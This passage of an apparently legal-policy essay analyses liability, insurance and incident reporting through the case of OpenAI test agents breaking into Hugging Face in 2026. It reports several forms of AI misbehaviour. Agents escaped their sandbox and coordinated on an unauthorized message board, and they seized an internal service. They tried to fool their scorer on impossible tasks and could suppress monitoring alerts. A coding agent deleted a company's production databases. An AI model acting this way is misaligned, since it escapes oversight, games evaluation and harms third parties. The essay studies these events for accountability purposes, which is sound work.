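All three measures are better suited to frequent problems than to rare disasters. Serious injuries are common enough in mining that one year's record helps predict the next year's, but the model in the testing example would almost certainly have a clean record until its disaster. Incident reports would help with the risk of such a disaster only if smaller failures had the same causes.

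A rule confined to SEC filings would also miss private developers. Allmendinger and colleagues report that OpenAI, which is private, is linked to more recorded incidents than any company that reports to the SEC except Alphabet. The mining law could be a model for covering private developers, because the inspectorate publishes the record of every mine and listed owners then repeat theirs to investors. California already requires large AI developers, listed or not, to report critical incidents to the state. If the state published those reports in a standard form, the SEC could require listed developers to copy them into their filings.

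## How the three tools help and hinder one another: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set the agents to attack practice targets inside an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure its models' capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents reached the internet, found login credentials exposed there, and used them to enter parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

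*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on July 20 and disclosed this the next day.

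The harm appears to have been small. Hugging Face said the agents reached only five customer datasets, all apparently linked to the tests, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also copied four of the company's private code repositories.

### Who could sue, and for what loss

Hugging Face would have good evidence of carelessness. On June 27 an alarm led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using an internal service to leave messages for one another and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5 their colleagues shut the service down after finding that agents had taken control of it. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response, and that the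 monitoring it uses in its products would have flagged the attack. Hugging Face could argue that a reasonable developer would have run that monitoring during the tests too. OpenAI could answer that the agents exploited software flaws nobody knew about.

Hugging Face's loss would mostly be the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. Negligence law often does not compensate purely economic losses, but California's computer crime statute lets the owner of a computer recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered it.

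Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, chose not to sue. He asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cybersecurity research and for complete records of what the agents did, according to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. iXBT's Russian-language article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) reports that his company, with about 200 employees, had neither the resources nor the wish for a long fight with the largest AI developers. A small company that works closely with frontier developers may well decide that even a strong claim is not worth pursuing.

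A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued instead on September 29. It alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to do so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Under California law, OpenAI can't use the agents' autonomy as a defense, but LASST would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, which looks difficult.

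LASST also has to show that the break-in harmed LASST itself. It claims it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. This argument has some chance, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association that had spent staff time countering an insurer's policy. LASST wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers and change how the company develops AI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

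California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state can sue without having suffered a loss of its own. It wants a court order, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

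The total depends on what counts as a violation, which no court has decided. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as a violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. Counting each of the 700 attacking agents would bring the total to $3.5 million, and counting each of the about 17,600 separate actions that Hugging Face's investigators recovered would bring it to $88 million. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could easily cost the company more than any of these sums.

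### Whether an insurer would pay

Hugging Face's own cyber insurance would probably cover its investigation. The law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that typical policies cover unauthorized access regardless of who or what is responsible. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* treats cover as less certain, because policies define the event that triggers it in different ways. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI has publicly reported a claim.

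If the insurer did pay, it could normally sue OpenAI in Hugging Face's place to recover the money, a right called subrogation. Delangue's decision not to sue might therefore not be final. Policies also tend to forbid customers from giving up this right after a loss, so Hugging Face could have risked its cover if it had promised not to sue in exchange for computing power.

OpenAI would find it harder to claim. Stewarts notes that its cyber policy would not automatically cover an attack on somebody else, and it may be difficult to call agents acting outside OpenAI's systems a "system failure". Errors and omissions insurance generally requires an allegation that the company itself did something wrong, which both lawsuits make. But LASST is asking for a court order instead of damages, and California law forbids insurers from paying penalties or legal costs in an unfair competition case that the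 attorney general brings. OpenAI would have to pay these itself, so insurance could not weaken its incentive to avoid them.

If a victim did sue for damages, the insurer might argue that the break-in was deliberate, citing Wijk and colleagues' finding that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. California does not allow insurance for a policyholder's wilful acts, but the policyholder is OpenAI, not the agents. In *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that an employer's careless supervision could count as an accident under its liability policy, even though the employee had abused a child on purpose. By analogy, OpenAI's careless supervision of its agents would be an accident too, but no court has yet applied the rule to AI.

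LASST's theory that OpenAI acted knowingly would help an insurer refuse to pay. This matters little to a plaintiff suing a company as rich as OpenAI, but someone harmed by a small developer would do better to allege carelessness, because the insurance might be the only money available.

The usual exclusion for state-backed cyberattacks would not apply, since no government was involved, but a broad AI exclusion probably would. Cover is even less certain when an agent misuses access its owner gave it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS (Infosecurity Magazine, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, 2026). Nobody had broken in, so a policy that covers intrusions might not pay.

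### What a listed company would have had to report

OpenAI is private, so the SEC's rule on cyber incidents did not apply to it. If OpenAI had been listed, the attack on Hugging Face might have fallen outside the rule. But the agents had also taken over parts of OpenAI's own research network, and the rule would probably have covered that if it was material.

If OpenAI had been a listed company and had decided on Monday, July 20, that the incident was material, it would have had to report it by July 24. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, three days before the rule would have required. If it had decided on July 6 that the takeover of an internal service, found on July 5, was material, it would have had to report that by July 10, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But managers could reasonably have thought that losing one internal service did not matter to investors.

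The number of incidents could have caused more trouble. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents by the time the state sued, but had told investigators about more than 80. If a listed company had given investors the smaller number as if it were complete, they could have sued it for telling them a half-truth.

### Whether legal exposure caused the pauses

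OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on July 25. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused some training for two weeks on models meant for release. In late September it held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns.

These pauses probably cost far more than the July break-in could in court. If a new model would have increased OpenAI's reported $50 billion of annualized revenue by 10 percent, each week of delay would cost about $96 million in revenue, more than the $88 million penalty in the most severe count above. The lost profit would be smaller, since OpenAI would also save the cost of serving customers.

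OpenAI may have been more worried about being sued over a worse accident. If continuing to test without better isolation carried a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion liability, the expected cost would be $100 million, enough to justify about a week's delay. The July attack also increased the legal risk of a repeat, because a jury is more likely to find a developer reckless if the developer has already seen the same thing happen. California alleges that another agent escaped on September 20, and that training continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the escape.

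The first known lawsuit came more than two months after OpenAI stopped training the research model. Legal pressure may still have influenced that decision, since companies try to anticipate lawsuits and OpenAI's outside lawyers were helping with the response. Timing is weak evidence either way. LASST sued in the same week that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but ABC News attributes that delay to security.

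Better evidence would be a memo or board minutes, written before a pause, comparing the cost of pausing with the damages OpenAI might owe. Plaintiffs can demand internal records, but the law usually lets a company withhold its lawyers' advice, and such a comparison would most likely appear there.

Another approach would be to compare organizations that face different legal risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute all disclosed that agents had escaped their controls, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center*. The AI Security Institute sells no models and probably faces much less risk from damages claims. If it paused its tests as readily as the companies did after comparable incidents, the companies' own judgement would be a more likely explanation than liability. If companies with more legal exposure paused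 for longer after similar failures, liability would look more important. The effect of public pressure would still be hard to separate from either, because incidents that lead to lawsuits also attract press coverage.

On the available evidence, the danger OpenAI had just discovered and the publicity that followed are enough to explain the pauses. Liability may have contributed, but no public evidence shows that it did.

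### What insurers learn from claims and investigations

Insurers base premiums on what their customers are likely to owe. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance per year of a break-in like this one, and better isolation would halve it. If the victim could recover $20 million, the isolation would save the developer's insurer $1 million a year in expected claims, and the insurer could pass some of that on as a discount. But if victims never sue, the isolation saves the insurer nothing. Delangue's restraint may have been sensible for Hugging Face, but it left insurers without a claim to help them estimate what such an attack could cost them.

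An independent investigation can supply some of the missing information. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the practice targets were impossible to attack in the intended way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. An insurer could require developers to remove impossible tasks, or to stop a test when agents start looking for a way out. In Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*, the law firm Browne Jacobson suggests simpler questions, such as whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system. Courts and investors could also use the investigation's findings to judge whether a developer took reasonable care.

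### How lawsuits discourage thorough investigations

A company that publishes an honest account of an accident helps the people who sue it. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI's spokesman cited the company's published reports as evidence that it takes the problem seriously.

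*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than 60 interviews to describe how companies respond to this risk after cyberattacks. US law generally protects confidential legal advice and documents prepared for a lawsuit from disclosure, so companies have their lawyers hire the technical investigators. The lawyers often limit who inside the company can read the findings and tell the investigators not to recommend improvements, so engineers may never learn how to prevent the next attack.

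Courts do not always accept this arrangement. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons. The decision helped the bank's customers, but it also gave other companies' lawyers a reason to put less in writing.

OpenAI hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers, but still published a 37-page technical account and gave Wijk and colleagues more than 1,000 unredacted records of agents' activity. Wijk and colleagues took no payment. OpenAI set the period they could investigate and could remove any non-public information from their report. They say that, apart from the removals they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The agreement did not let them investigate the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards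 and planned repairs, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

Those are among the first things a jury or an insurer would want to know. Lawyers did not necessarily choose the limits, since the investigators had only six days on the premises and OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, where two of the three investigators work, wants outside researchers to trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months.

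### Keeping incident reports out of court

Governments could require companies to report incidents and promise that plaintiffs can't use the reports. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate. If the complaint is accurate, the gap between the 27 public incidents and the more than 80 disclosed to California's investigators supports his view.

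The 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks offers a model. It bars courts from admitting as evidence the reports that companies send to the government, or documents created only to prepare those reports. Plaintiffs can still demand a company's ordinary logs and emails. Similarly, lawyers in a suit for damages over a plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident reports, but they can generally use its investigators' factual findings.

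OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about $400,000 worth of free computing on its models, which they used to analyse the agents' messages and records. If a court excluded an analysis like theirs, a plaintiff might have to pay to repeat it, and a small company with $200,000 of losses would give up its claim.

A narrower rule could protect only a company's opinions about the causes and its ideas for preventing a repeat. Victims would still get the timeline, the alerts staff received and the underlying records, and the company would lose its protection if it concealed an incident. Plaintiffs would lose some persuasive admissions, but engineers could write down their analysis of what went wrong without plaintiffs using it against the company.

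### Insurance for directors

Shareholders can sue directors who ignore a serious danger, but directors rarely pay with their own money. In 2021 Boeing's directors settled a shareholder suit for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The shareholders had accused them of neglecting safety before two crashes of the 737 Max killed 346 people.

Companies buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance to cover such suits, as well as claims that they misled investors. *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), by Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, draws on interviews with more than 100 people in the business. It reports that insurers did little to supervise the companies they covered, and that premiums varied too little with risk to deter much misconduct. The policies usually exclude fraud, but only after a final court ruling has established it, and most cases settle before then. D&O insurance can therefore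 remove much of the threat meant to make directors ask about a model's safety tests or describe them honestly to investors.

Some insurers now want to exclude AI from D&O policies. The law firm Fenwick warns that others narrow the cover less visibly by changing definitions. In Delaware, a company can generally reimburse directors for their legal costs when shareholders sue on the company's behalf, but not for a settlement like Boeing's. An AI exclusion could therefore put directors' own money at risk. That risk might lead a board to ask why its staff let a test continue after an alarm, or it might deter cautious people from joining the board.

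Baker and Griffith would keep the insurance but make companies publish their premiums and coverage limits. If every listed AI developer had to do this, investors could see which company had the board that insurers considered riskiest, though a developer's size and share price would also affect its premium.
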